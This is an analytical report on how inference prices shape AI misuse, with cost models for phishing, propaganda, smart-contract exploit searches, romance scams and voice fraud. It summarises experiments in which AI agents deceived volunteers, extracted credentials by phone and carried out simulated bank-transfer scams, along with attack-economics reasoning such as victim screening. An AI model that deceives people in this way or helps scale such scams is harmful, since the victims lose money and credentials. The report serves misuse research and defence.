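# How the Price of AI Inference Affects Which Misuse Happens

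## What it costs to run a model, and who normally pays

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output. Each run costs money, and the amount varies enormously between uses. At the list prices of November 2026, a cheap model writes a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into handing over a password or money) for about a fiftieth of a cent. A hundred AI agents searching a program for unknown security flaws, each working for several hours on one of the best models, cost nearly $4,800 in total, about as much as 24 million of those emails.

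People who misuse AI have to buy inference like everyone else, unless they can get somebody else to pay for it. Providers also make misuse harder with usage limits, payment checks and account bans. Together with the price of inference, these measures probably stop some misuse but not all of it. To work out which misuse they stop, we first need to know what providers charge and who pays.

### Tokens and list prices

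Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often only part of a word, and providers charge by the token. OpenAI's rates depend on the model and the kind of token. Input tokens are what the user sends, and output tokens are what the model writes. Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and kept, so sending it again costs less.

Anthropic's *Pricing* page gives the rates for its Claude models. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, a post by the software developer Willison (2026), gives the November rates for OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI published the rate for its cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, in September. The last column below applies these rates to one phishing email, assuming 500 tokens of instructions and a 300-token reply.

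| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 1.6 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 0.8 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 0.4 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.02 cents |

The model at the top of the table costs 80 times as much as the one at the bottom. Writing ten million emails would cost $160,000 with Fable 5.2 and $2,000 with Haiku 5.5, so a fraudster's choice of model affects the cost far more than any discount does.

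Providers offer discounts, mostly to customers who can wait. Anthropic halves its rates for large batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. OpenAI takes 30% off its newest models for background work with a two-hour completion window, and 40% off for an eight-hour window. Customers who want faster answers pay more. For example, a faster version of Fable 5.2 costs double.

The price of a token is also a poor guide to the price of a task, because the same request can use many tokens or few. Willison gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same request, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, at several "effort" settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering. The drawing cost about 12 cents at the "high" setting and 89 cents at the maximum.

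### Who gets the bill

Developers usually buy access by the token. They open an account and create an API key, a secret string that lets a program use the model at the key owner's expense. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that many providers set no limit on an account's token use and send the bill at the end of a cycle. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace, for example, get a monthly invoice and cannot prepay. The key's owner therefore pays for all use of the key, including use by a thief, and may learn the amount weeks later. Inside a company, the employee who decides how heavily to use the model rarely pays the bill.

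Most individuals who pay for a model pay a flat monthly fee. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, puts Claude Pro at $20 a month and Google's plans at between $19.99 and $200. These plans can include the best models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists Pro among the plans that offer Fable, and Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) reports that the $100 and $200 ChatGPT plans included what was then OpenAI's top model, with a cap on messages. At list price, $20 buys half a million output tokens from Fable 5.2. A subscriber can use more or less than that, and each message costs nothing extra until they reach the plan's limit. Without a limit, the heaviest users could cost the provider far more than they pay.

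Google lets developers use some of its Gemini models for free and covers the computing costs itself. Only paying developers get its most advanced models, higher rate limits (caps on how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given time), and a promise that Google won't use their content to improve its products. Free users therefore apparently give Google some data.

The remaining route avoids the AI company. Some developers publish the parameters of their models, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. The user pays for hardware and electricity. Nobody meters the tokens, and there is no account to ban. Willison ran one of these models, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop in November 2026. Hosting companies also charge by the token to run open-weight models, so a user without the hardware can still use them cheaply.

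The drawback of open-weight models is that they lag behind closed ones. According to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026 was as capable as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That delay hardly matters for writing emails, but it might matter a great deal for finding flaws that defenders have not yet found.

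### Why an agent costs more than a chat

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes a step, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result, and takes another. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the software sends it the whole record of the session each time. Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the bill therefore grows with the square of the session's length.

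Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record: 500 written by the model and 1,500 returned by its tools. Because the software resends the accumulated history at each step, a session of *n* steps sends 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of history. That is about 40 million tokens for 200 steps and about 160 million for 400, although the model writes only 200,000 tokens in the longer session. At half a minute a step, 400 steps take a little over three hours. At Fable 5.2's ordinary rates, that session would cost $1,277 for input and $8 for output.

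Caching removes most of that bill. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store new text from a Fable 5.2 session for five minutes, and $0.20 per million to read it back. The same session then costs about $8 for storing, $32 for reading and $8 for output, or $48 in all.

An ordinary chat of ten 200-token questions and ten 300-token answers comes to 27,500 tokens, because the model processes the earlier conversation again with each new question. It costs about 32 cents on the same model, even without caching. The agent handles nearly 6,000 times as many tokens and costs about 150 times as much.

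These results depend heavily on how much the agent does in an hour. In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour coding session on the cheaper Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 58 cents. Under the assumptions above, 50,000 input tokens would cover only seven or eight steps. An agent that took a hundred steps in the hour would cost about $4 on Opus 5.5 with caching. Because the amount of work in an hour varies, a cost estimate that gives only the hours is hard to trust.

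Long searches also need repeated runs, because an agent that can find a flaw will often miss it. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) describes a search in which a researcher ran one prompt 100 times and the model correctly identified the flaw in 8 runs. The $4,800 search consists of 100 sessions at $48 each.

### Two price trends

The claims that AI is getting much cheaper and that it is getting more expensive can both be true, because they are about different things.

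The price of any given level of AI ability has fallen. Epoch AI measured how fast the price of matching an earlier model's score fell over three years on six benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models. The rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and was 40-fold a year for GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33 on that test and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53 and cost 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI cautioned that the steepest falls all came in the last year of its data and might not continue.

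Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given score fell very fast, but the rate depends on the test. The paper cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell approximately 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, with the price of economy models halving every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years. Those rates equal annual drops of about 47% and 36%, far smaller than Epoch AI's 40-fold figure. The figures probably differ because Du tracks classes of product, and an economy model of 2026 can do far more than one of 2023. Epoch AI instead tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, whichever product provides it.

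For easy misuse tasks, the relevant price figure is the one for a fixed level of ability. Writing a passable phishing email requires no more ability from a model in 2026 than it did in 2023, so the fraudster benefits from the full drop in price.

Prices have fallen much less for people who need the best available model. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 in 2023, $37.50 per million tokens, matches an average that counts three input tokens for every output token. Averaged the same way, Fable 5.2 costs $16. The price of a token from a leading model has therefore fallen by little more than half in over three and a half years, while the number of tokens people want from one has grown. Gundlach and colleagues similarly point out that much of the progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models.

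Longer tasks cost even more. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on a problem for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. If a thousand agents each ran a $48 session, the job would cost $48,000.

Willison's pelican drawings show that a lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill. GPT-6.2 Astra costs a fifth less per token than GPT-6 Astra. At high effort, the cost of the drawing fell from 18 cents to 12, but at maximum effort it rose from 63 cents to 89. These figures come from one drawing per setting, so they don't establish a trend, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that the new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

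Whether top prices fall further depends partly on supply, which is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity itself had grown 2.6-fold. Demand may be growing even faster. In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents, valued at list prices, roughly every month. These researchers are not typical customers, and no one can sustain that pace for long, but usage growing that fast would outgrow a year's increase in capacity within a few months.

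Unit 42 says that AI processing power is scarce and that the cost of access to the best models is soaring. It gives no data on prices over time, and its parent company sells protection against the theft of that access. The list prices of both Fable and Astra fell by a fifth with their latest versions, so "soaring" describes total spending better than the price per token. The claim of scarcity is more plausible, and scarcity would affect attackers through usage limits as well as price.

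### What an attacker really pays

List prices alone don't explain an attacker's decisions. *Marginal cost* is the cost of one more attempt, excluding what the attacker has already spent on setup. For a fraudster who has already built a fake bank website and bought a list of addresses, the marginal cost of another email is a fiftieth of a cent for the text, plus the cost of sending it. On a subscription, the text adds no cost up to the usage limit. If the model runs on the fraudster's own computer, the text costs a little electricity.

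The *effective price* is what the attacker gives up per token, including money, time, replaced accounts and forgone resale. Suppose a $20 subscription yields five million output tokens before the provider closes the account. The attacker has paid $4 per million, a tenth of Fable 5.2's list price for output, and must now spend time opening another account. Stolen access also has an effective price if the thief could have sold it instead.

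*Uplift* is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the best alternative. A gang that already has phishing emails that work gets little uplift from a model that writes new ones, so it has little reason to pay even a small price for it. The same gang might get a lot of uplift from a model that translates those emails into twenty languages.

Putting a value on any of these quantities requires a *threat model*, which is an explicit description of who might attack, with what resources, for what gain and by what steps. A $4,800 search for flaws is a large expense for a teenager hoping to impress friends, but a trivial one for an intelligence agency that wants to get into a particular network.

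## When an attempt at misuse pays for itself

An attacker who wants a profit makes an attempt when the expected gain is larger than the expected cost. For an attempt that uses a language model, the condition is

*sV* > *rT* + *W* + *D* + *F* + *P*

where *s* is the chance of success and *V* is what success is worth to the attacker. The right-hand side adds up the costs:

- *rT* is inference, the number of tokens in the attempt (*T*) times the price of each (*r*).
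- *W* is labour, meaning wages and the attacker's own time converted to money.
- *D* is delivery, meaning whatever it costs to get the output to the victim and the proceeds back.
- *F* is friction, any cost besides the token price that a provider puts on use, such as replacing a banned account.
- *P* is expected punishment, the chance of getting caught times the cost of the penalty.

An effective price would fold friction into *r*. Keeping the two apart avoids counting the same banned account twice.

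Solving for *r* gives the break-even price, the highest inference price at which the attempt still pays:

break-even price = (*sV* − *W* − *D* − *F* − *P*) ÷ *T*

Suppose one phishing email in 50,000 brings in $500, so the average email brings in one cent. If everything except inference costs 0.3 cents per email, 0.7 cents is left for the email's 800 tokens, which gives a break-even price of $8.75 per million tokens. The fraudster makes money with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which averages $5 per million tokens on this job, and loses money with Claude Opus 5.5, which averages $10. If the other costs came to more than a cent, the emails would lose money even with free inference, so the price of tokens would not be the deterrent.

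The chance of success is often tiny, because an attacker searching for a weakness also pays to check the places that don't have one. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) studied smart contracts, programs that automatically hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain. Their version of *s* is the product of the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, the chance of finishing before the opportunity closes, and the agent's success rate on flawed contracts. Their best agent cost $3.59 per contract and succeeded in 54% of runs on contracts with known flaws. If one contract in a thousand has a flaw, the attacker spends $3,590 to reach it and then fails almost half the time, so the flaw has to be worth roughly $6,600 for the attacker to break even. Gervais and Zhou put the break-even point at about $6,000.

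An experiment by Xiao, Killian and colleagues in October 2025 came very close to breaking even. They ran an agent built on GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently launched contracts, using a simulated blockchain so that no one lost money. The runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and the agent found two previously unknown flaws worth $3,694 in total. On average, a flaw cost $1,738 to find and brought in $1,847, a profit of $109. A price rise of just over 6% would have eliminated that profit. Paying a skilled programmer for a few hours would have done the same, since the calculation counts only the cost of inference.

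The condition covers a single attempt, but for an attack to be worth starting, it must also recover the cost of setting up. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of it). Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software, because attacking a program with ten million users costs more than attacking one with 10,000, but not a thousand times more.

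Cheap inference lowers the setup cost and can make small targets worth attacking. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them, and 19 were real. But people had to check all 54 by hand, so labour was still a substantial cost.

### The argument that price deters misuse

The claim that inference prices deter misuse rests on five premises:

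1. Attackers weigh cost against gain.
2. Inference is a large enough share of their costs for its price to matter.
3. Attackers pay for the inference themselves.
4. They have no cheaper substitute.
5. The charge burdens legitimate users less than it burdens attackers.

Each of these has an obvious objection. Evidence from email spam, account bans, hijacked computers, stolen access and reported attacks tests how serious the objections are.

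Many attackers are not after money. Carlini and colleagues mention curiosity, ideology, disruption, the theft of trade secrets and national security as other motives. The price of inference still limits these attackers because they have budgets. If a session costs $48, a budget of $10,000 buys 208 sessions, and at ten times the price it buys 20. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) models an attacker who wants to break into as many real machines as possible with a fixed number of tokens. Some of the machines are honeypots, which are decoys that defenders set up, and tokens used on a decoy can't be used on a real target.

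For an attacker like this, *V* is the most they would give up to get the same result another way. An intelligence agency that could get a set of files by paying an insider $50,000 has no reason to spend more than that on tokens. Price therefore limits how many targets the attacker can pursue, but gives little protection to a single target they badly want.

Many attackers don't calculate carefully, which is a harder problem for the argument. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, asks whether propagandists look for the cheapest method or settle for one that works. Faked images and videos remained a minor part of Russian propaganda for years after the technology became available. Some networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, apparently by accident, even though Musser calculates that adapting an open-weight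 model would have been cheaper for fairly small campaigns. A government office funded according to the size of its staff may not want to save labour. People who ignore savings will probably ignore small price rises too, and may care more about how easy a tool is to use.

Some attackers also avoid paying by using stolen API keys, free plans or other people's accounts. For them, *r* is often close to zero, whatever the list price.

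Those who do pay can often switch to something cheaper. An attacker with a good alternative will pay only for the improvement over it, which lowers the most they will spend. *CyberChainBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on flawed smart contracts, gave DeepSeek V4 an exploit score of 36.6% at 37 cents per case. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. An attacker who could not afford Opus would lose little by using DeepSeek.

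The better model can still be worth buying. Opus costs $4.08 more per attempt than DeepSeek. If the scores are chances of success, it adds 5.7 percentage points, so it is worth the extra money whenever a success is worth more than about $72. Some smart contracts hold millions of dollars. But twelve attempts with DeepSeek cost the same as one with Opus, and they might work better.

The substitute may be a tool that doesn't use AI. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. An ordinary scanning tool found just over 300 for $1.50. A language model found over 600, but even the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. They calculated that the model was worth using only if each password was worth more than 40 cents.

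A high price may not hurt attackers more than everyone else. Gervais and Zhou calculated that, when one smart contract in a thousand is flawed, attackers make a profit once a flaw is worth $6,000, while defenders need it to be worth $60,000, so a price rise would stop the defenders first. Both can run the same scan at the same price, but the attacker takes the money in the contract, while the defender presumably gets a much smaller reward for reporting the flaw.

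The remaining question is what share of an attacker's costs goes to inference. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that cheap inference does not make a finished exploit equally cheap. A suspected flaw, a confirmed flaw and a working exploit have different buyers and prices, and a model's first list of suspected flaws may have no value to an attacker. The share therefore has to be worked out separately for each kind of misuse, as Musser did for propaganda.

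### What inference adds to the cost of propaganda

Musser compared the cost of a short social media post written by a person with the cost of one drafted by a language model. The comparison leaves out what a post is worth. It assumes that the propagandist will publish the posts anyway and wants to produce them cheaply.

The cost figures for human writers come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, mainly the Internet Research Agency, a company that paid people to post political messages online. Pay ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and writers produced between 5 and 25 posts an hour. Musser drew values at random from these ranges many times and got an average cost of 44 cents per post.

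For inference, Musser assumed 40 tokens per post. At the time, GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens, or about a quarter of a cent per post. A model from the company Cohere cost a quarter as much. Propagandists who ran a model on their own equipment might have paid more, so Musser allowed for costs of up to 2.4 cents per post, with an average of about one cent.

If no one checks the posts, the model wins easily. It saves 43 cents each time, and a propagandist who spent $600 on setup would recover it after about 1,400 posts. Musser thought that most campaigns would want a person to check the drafts, because quality and consistency matter to them. Let *h* be the human cost of writing a post, *a* the number of times faster it is to prompt the model and review a draft than to write a post, *i* the inference cost of a draft, and *u* the share of drafts that are usable. The cost of a usable post is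 then

(*h*/*a* + *i*) ÷ *u*

The division by *u* is there because the propagandist also pays for the drafts that end up in the bin. This method is cheaper than human writing when

*u* > 1/*a* + *i*/*h*

Musser took *a* to be between 2 and 10, based on studies of programmers who used AI to write code. Over Musser's ranges, 1/*a* averages 0.20 and *i*/*h* averages about 0.04. Together they account for Musser's main result, that the model saves money once about 25% of its drafts are usable. The 95% interval for this threshold is 12% to 51%, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the speed of review. Free inference would lower the threshold only to about 20%.

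The cost per post also depends little on the price of inference. Suppose review is five times as fast as writing and 75% of drafts are usable. Reviewing a draft costs 8.8 cents and inference adds one cent, so a usable post costs 9.8 ÷ 0.75, or about 13.1 cents. If inference were free, a usable post would cost 11.7 cents, saving the propagandist about 10%. Switching from human writers to the model saves much more, about 70%. In a companion article for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Musser put the saving from that switch at more than $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts.

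Several of these inputs are now out of date. Du reports that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to less than 50 cents in early 2026. Musser also left out prompt tokens, which can outnumber those in a short post. The next table keeps the human costs, review speed and usable share from the example above, but adds a 500-token prompt and uses November 2026 prices, including OpenAI's rate for GPT-6 Luna.

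| Inference | Cost per draft | Cost per usable post | Saving if inference were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musser's 2023 average | 1 cent | 13.1 cents | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.56 cents | 12.5 cents | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.007 cents | 11.7 cents | 0.1% |

With a cheap model, inference now makes up almost none of the total cost. The best models would cost somewhat more than the table shows if they reasoned at length before answering, but writing a short political post hardly requires that.

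The wages are also old, from reports published between 2014 and 2022, and today's models surely write more usable posts than the models of 2023 did. But better drafts reduce the costs of review and inference in the same proportion, so inference's share doesn't change. Faster review raises that share. If people checked only a small sample of the drafts, so that review took a fiftieth as long as writing, inference would make up 39% of the cost with one of the best models, but still less than 1% with GPT-6 Luna.

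Without any review, inference is the entire cost of writing. Ten million posts would cost about $700 with GPT-6 Luna and $56,000 with the best models. Musser cites an estimate that the Internet Research Agency had a budget of $10 million in 2014, and contracts showing that governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020. Even $56,000 is less than 1% of the agency's estimated budget.

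The same equation gives the price at which human writers would become competitive again. In the example, the propagandist breaks even when a draft costs 44 × (0.75 − 0.20), or about 24 cents. That is 43 times the cost of a draft from one of the best models and roughly 3,500 times the cost of one from GPT-6 Luna. Musser's calculation also leaves out the upkeep of fake accounts, which often costs more than the writing, so inference is an even smaller part of the full budget. Price alone is therefore unlikely to deter propaganda, though Musser goes on to add account bans and open-weight models to the calculation.

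### How long until an attack pays

The price of inference matters much more in an attack like the search for flawed smart contracts, where inference may be the largest cost. Prices that deter such an attack today may not deter it for long. Carlini and colleagues argue that, whether or not their email search is profitable now, it eventually will be because models will get cheaper.

A date follows from how fast prices fall. Suppose the inference for one success now costs *C*, and the price of the same ability falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*^*t*. The attack starts to pay when that equals the break-even cost *B*, which is the value of a success minus all the other costs. Therefore

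years to wait = log(*C*/*B*) ÷ log(*g*)

Xiao and colleagues spent $1,738 on inference per flaw, and each flaw brought in $1,847. If labour, delivery, friction and the risk of punishment would have cost a real attacker another $1,347, that would leave $500 for inference. The inference cost would then have to fall by a factor of about 3.5 for the attacker to break even.

How long that takes depends on the choice of *g*. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used data from a large online marketplace for model access and found that the quality-adjusted price of inference falls by 71% a year, a factor of about 3.4. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of reaching a given score on difficult tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For the lowest band of scores on a science test, it fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year.

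| Estimate | Yearly factor | Wait | The attack pays from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress*, lowest scores | 1.7 | 2.4 years | February 2028 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.4 | 1 year | October 2026 |
| *The Price of Progress*, slower general rate | 5 | 9 months | July 2026 |
| *The Price of Progress*, faster general rate | 10 | 6½ months | April 2026 |

The slowest rate probably doesn't apply here, because finding these flaws required some of the best models of 2025. Xiao and colleagues also found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models, in just under six months. At that pace, the cost would fall about 11-fold in a year even if token prices stayed the same. On these assumptions, the attack was probably profitable before the end of 2026.

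The formula holds everything except the price of inference constant. In practice, the value of a success may also fall, because cheaper inference helps rival thieves and defenders, who can get to a contract first. Four days after the agent found one of the two flaws, a real attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000. Someone else rescued the money at risk from the other flaw and returned it to its owners.

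Attackers also have to keep switching models to benefit from falling prices. Zhang and colleagues found that prices fall almost entirely because new models offer more for the money, while the prices of existing models stay roughly the same. An attacker who built everything around one model in 2025 might still be paying the same price for it a year later.

If an attack's costs other than inference exceed the value of a success, *B* is negative and no fall in inference prices will make it profitable, contrary to what Carlini and colleagues suggest. Attacks that always need the best available model may not get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the leading models on its tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

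Where the formula does apply, it also gives the effect of deliberately raising the price. Multiplying the price by *k* delays the date when the attack becomes profitable by log(*k*) ÷ log(*g*) years. If every supplier charged ten times as much, the delay would be a little under two years at Zhang and colleagues' rate, and one year if prices fell 10-fold a year.

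## Which kinds of misuse are sensitive to the price

Inference is a tiny share of the cost of propaganda, so its price hardly affects that kind of misuse. Other kinds need far more tokens, or have much larger costs that a model can't reduce. They fall into four rough classes. The costs in the table come from experiments and from November 2026 list prices, and the shares are rougher estimates.

| Kind of misuse | Inference per attempt | Inference's share of the cost | What a success is worth |
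|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised messages | 0.02 to 1.3 cents per email | Small with a cheap model | Often one person's password or savings |
| Long conversations and phone calls | About 35 cents per call, or $1 to $63 a month per text conversation | Large if the model replaces a worker | Up to hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Searching for software flaws | About $1 to several hundred dollars per run | Often the largest | From about $1,000 to many millions |
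| Biological weapons | About $65 for eight weeks of advice | Very small beside laboratory work | Not measured in money |

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks on internet users into scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, and non-scalable attacks, which take effort for every person. Mass phishing is scalable. Once the infrastructure is in place, ten million emails cost hardly more to send than five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a Threatpost news report on Herley's talk. Fraud that requires studying each target is non-scalable, because a fraudster who spends a day studying one company director has to spend another day on the next.

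Attacking *N* people costs *K* + *cN*, where *K* is the setup cost and *c* is the cost per person. The attack is scalable when *c* is close to zero. Suppose a mass mailer and a targeted fraudster each have $1,000 left after setup. The mass mailer sends identical emails at a tenth of a cent each and reaches a million people. The targeted fraudster pays someone $5 to research and write each email, and reaches 200. The targeted fraudster has to make 5,000 times as much per person to earn the same amount.

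A targeted attacker needs victims worth far more than average, and very few people are. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that this value must be visible and concentrated in a few people. Herley offered this as a reason only a small fraction of internet users seemed to become victims each year, even though many neglected basic precautions. Herley's later paper, *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, argues that many technically possible attacks make no economic sense, because attackers who want money need methods that scale or an efficient way to find good targets.

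Language models lower *c* when the work required for each target consists of reading and writing. An attack that was once profitable only against company directors may then be profitable against almost anyone. The smaller the remaining *c*, the closer the attack comes to the scalable group.

### Personalised messages

Spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one person, used to take effort for every target. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) automated most of that effort. They picked 200 public Instagram accounts at random and had five language models write 17,916 emails based on each person's posts. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough to tailor the emails.

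The paper's estimate of 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email looks too low for GPT-4, the most successful of the five models. GPT-4 used an average of 553 input tokens and 208 output tokens per email, which cost 1.2 cents at the paper's quoted prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. That figure apparently excludes the earlier step of having a model describe each person's photos. At November 2026 prices, the same tokens cost 1.3 cents with Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.016 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5. Refusals add a little to the cost. GPT-4's safeguards blocked 18% of 1,750 test requests, so a fraudster would need about a fifth more attempts per usable email.

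The reported success rates, from 60% for the weakest model to 94% for GPT-4, describe the generated emails, not how many people they fooled. For ethical reasons, the researchers never sent the emails to the people they were about. Instead, they asked 70 paid volunteers to rate how suspicious emails seemed on a five-point scale. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and real phishing emails 4.44. Genuine office emails, shown alongside the AI-written ones, averaged 3.11, so the AI-written emails seemed slightly less suspicious than real correspondence. But the volunteers were not the targets and couldn't tell whether the personal details were right. A target might find a stranger's email about their own holiday more convincing than a volunteer would, or much more unsettling.

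If sending an email costs 0.1 cents and Haiku 5.5 writes it, Herley's targeted fraudster pays 0.116 cents per email and can reach about 860,000 people with $1,000, instead of 200. To match the return per dollar of sending everyone the same email, each personalised email has to bring in only 16% more on average. Personalisation probably achieves that easily. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding details from a person's social network raised the success rate from 16% to 72%, a factor of 4.5.

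A tenfold price rise would bring the cost to 0.26 cents per email. Personalised emails would then have to work 2.6 times as well as identical ones, which is still less than 4.5. With Fable 5.2 they already have to work about 14 times as well, so the best models make sense only for richer targets. A fraudster would respond to a price rise by switching to a cheaper model, so the emails would probably still go out. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues think that delivery is now the hard part, for example getting past spam filters. If delivery costs more than a tenth of a cent, the price of tokens matters even less.

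### Conversations and phone calls

A romance scam can take weeks of messages. In one type, romance baiting, criminals befriend someone online and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them low-level scammers who had survived trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by following scripts. Senior staff handled the final stage, when the victim pays.

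A language model can do much of the scripted work, perhaps better than people can. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with a human partner and an AI agent, without telling them that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. The sample was small, and the human partners had only six hours of training and far less experience than real scammers.

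Even so, insiders reported no case of full automation. They said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model by the token. This is the most direct evidence that the price of inference has affected how criminals work, although it comes from interviews rather than financial records.

As a rough calculation, suppose an agent rereads 5,000 tokens of instructions, invented life story and recent conversation before each 50-token reply, and sends 50 replies a day for 30 days. Without caching, the conversation costs about 79 cents with Haiku 5.5, $16 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $63 with Fable 5.2. Replacing a worker who handles 30 such conversations would cost $24, $473 or $1,890 a month. Feeding, housing and guarding a captive worker surely costs more than $24 a month, so the insiders' explanation may already be out of date for cheap models. At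 ten times the price, Haiku would cost $236 a month, and the worker might be cheaper again.

That would not stop the scam, because even the Fable bill is small beside the proceeds of one success. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The price does affect whether a trafficked person or a model writes the messages. Many workers already write with a model's help. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. They copied and pasted text, mostly using ordinary consumer accounts, which don't charge by the token.

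Cheaper conversations also change whom scammers pursue. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that scammers lose money pursuing people who never pay, so when good victims are rare, scammers can profitably attack far fewer of them. An absurd opening email helps because it puts off people who would have dropped out later. Romance scammers also drop people who have little money or seldom reply. If a successful scam brings in $20,000 and a conversation costs $20, the scammer needs one victim in every 1,000 conversations to break even. At $1 per conversation, one in 20,000 is enough, so the scammer has much less reason to screen people out.

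Phone fraud needs more than a language model. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an automated caller on 240 paid volunteers, who played secretaries at an invented company. The caller tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number, all of them fake, and succeeded with 52% of the volunteers. The success rate was 77% among those who had no warning and 33% among those with the strongest warning.

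Each call cost 38.5 cents: 27.7 for synthetic speech, 6.5 for the language model, 3.2 for the phone line and 1.1 for speech recognition. The researchers give the language model's share as 12.5%, but it works out to 17% from their itemised costs. Speech synthesis and recognition also run on trained models, and counting them as inference brings its share of the cost to 92%.

The researchers estimate that a successful call costs between 50 cents and $1.16, depending on how wary people are. Real fraudsters would succeed much less often, because many people don't answer the phone or hang up at once. If one call in 500 worked, each success would cost about $190. Human callers may also be cheaper than machines. The calls averaged 109 seconds, and a person earning $3 an hour would be paid 9 cents for that time, plus wages for the wait between calls.

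Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, had GPT-4o carry out the theft itself, for example by logging into a bank account during the call. They tried five scams five times each, and 9 of the 25 attempts worked. They report an average cost of under 75 cents per successful scam, but that counts only the attempts that worked. The bank transfer worked once in five tries, and that attempt cost $2.51. If each failure cost as much, a successful transfer costs $12.55. Applying the same correction to all five scams gives an average of about $1.80 per success. A researcher played a gullible victim each time, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could persuade anyone.

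### Searching for software flaws

Inference can be most of the cost of searching for software flaws, because the search consists of reading code and testing ideas. Spending more on a weak agent used to achieve little. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many models' performance levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. That has changed since November 2025, and in tests with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

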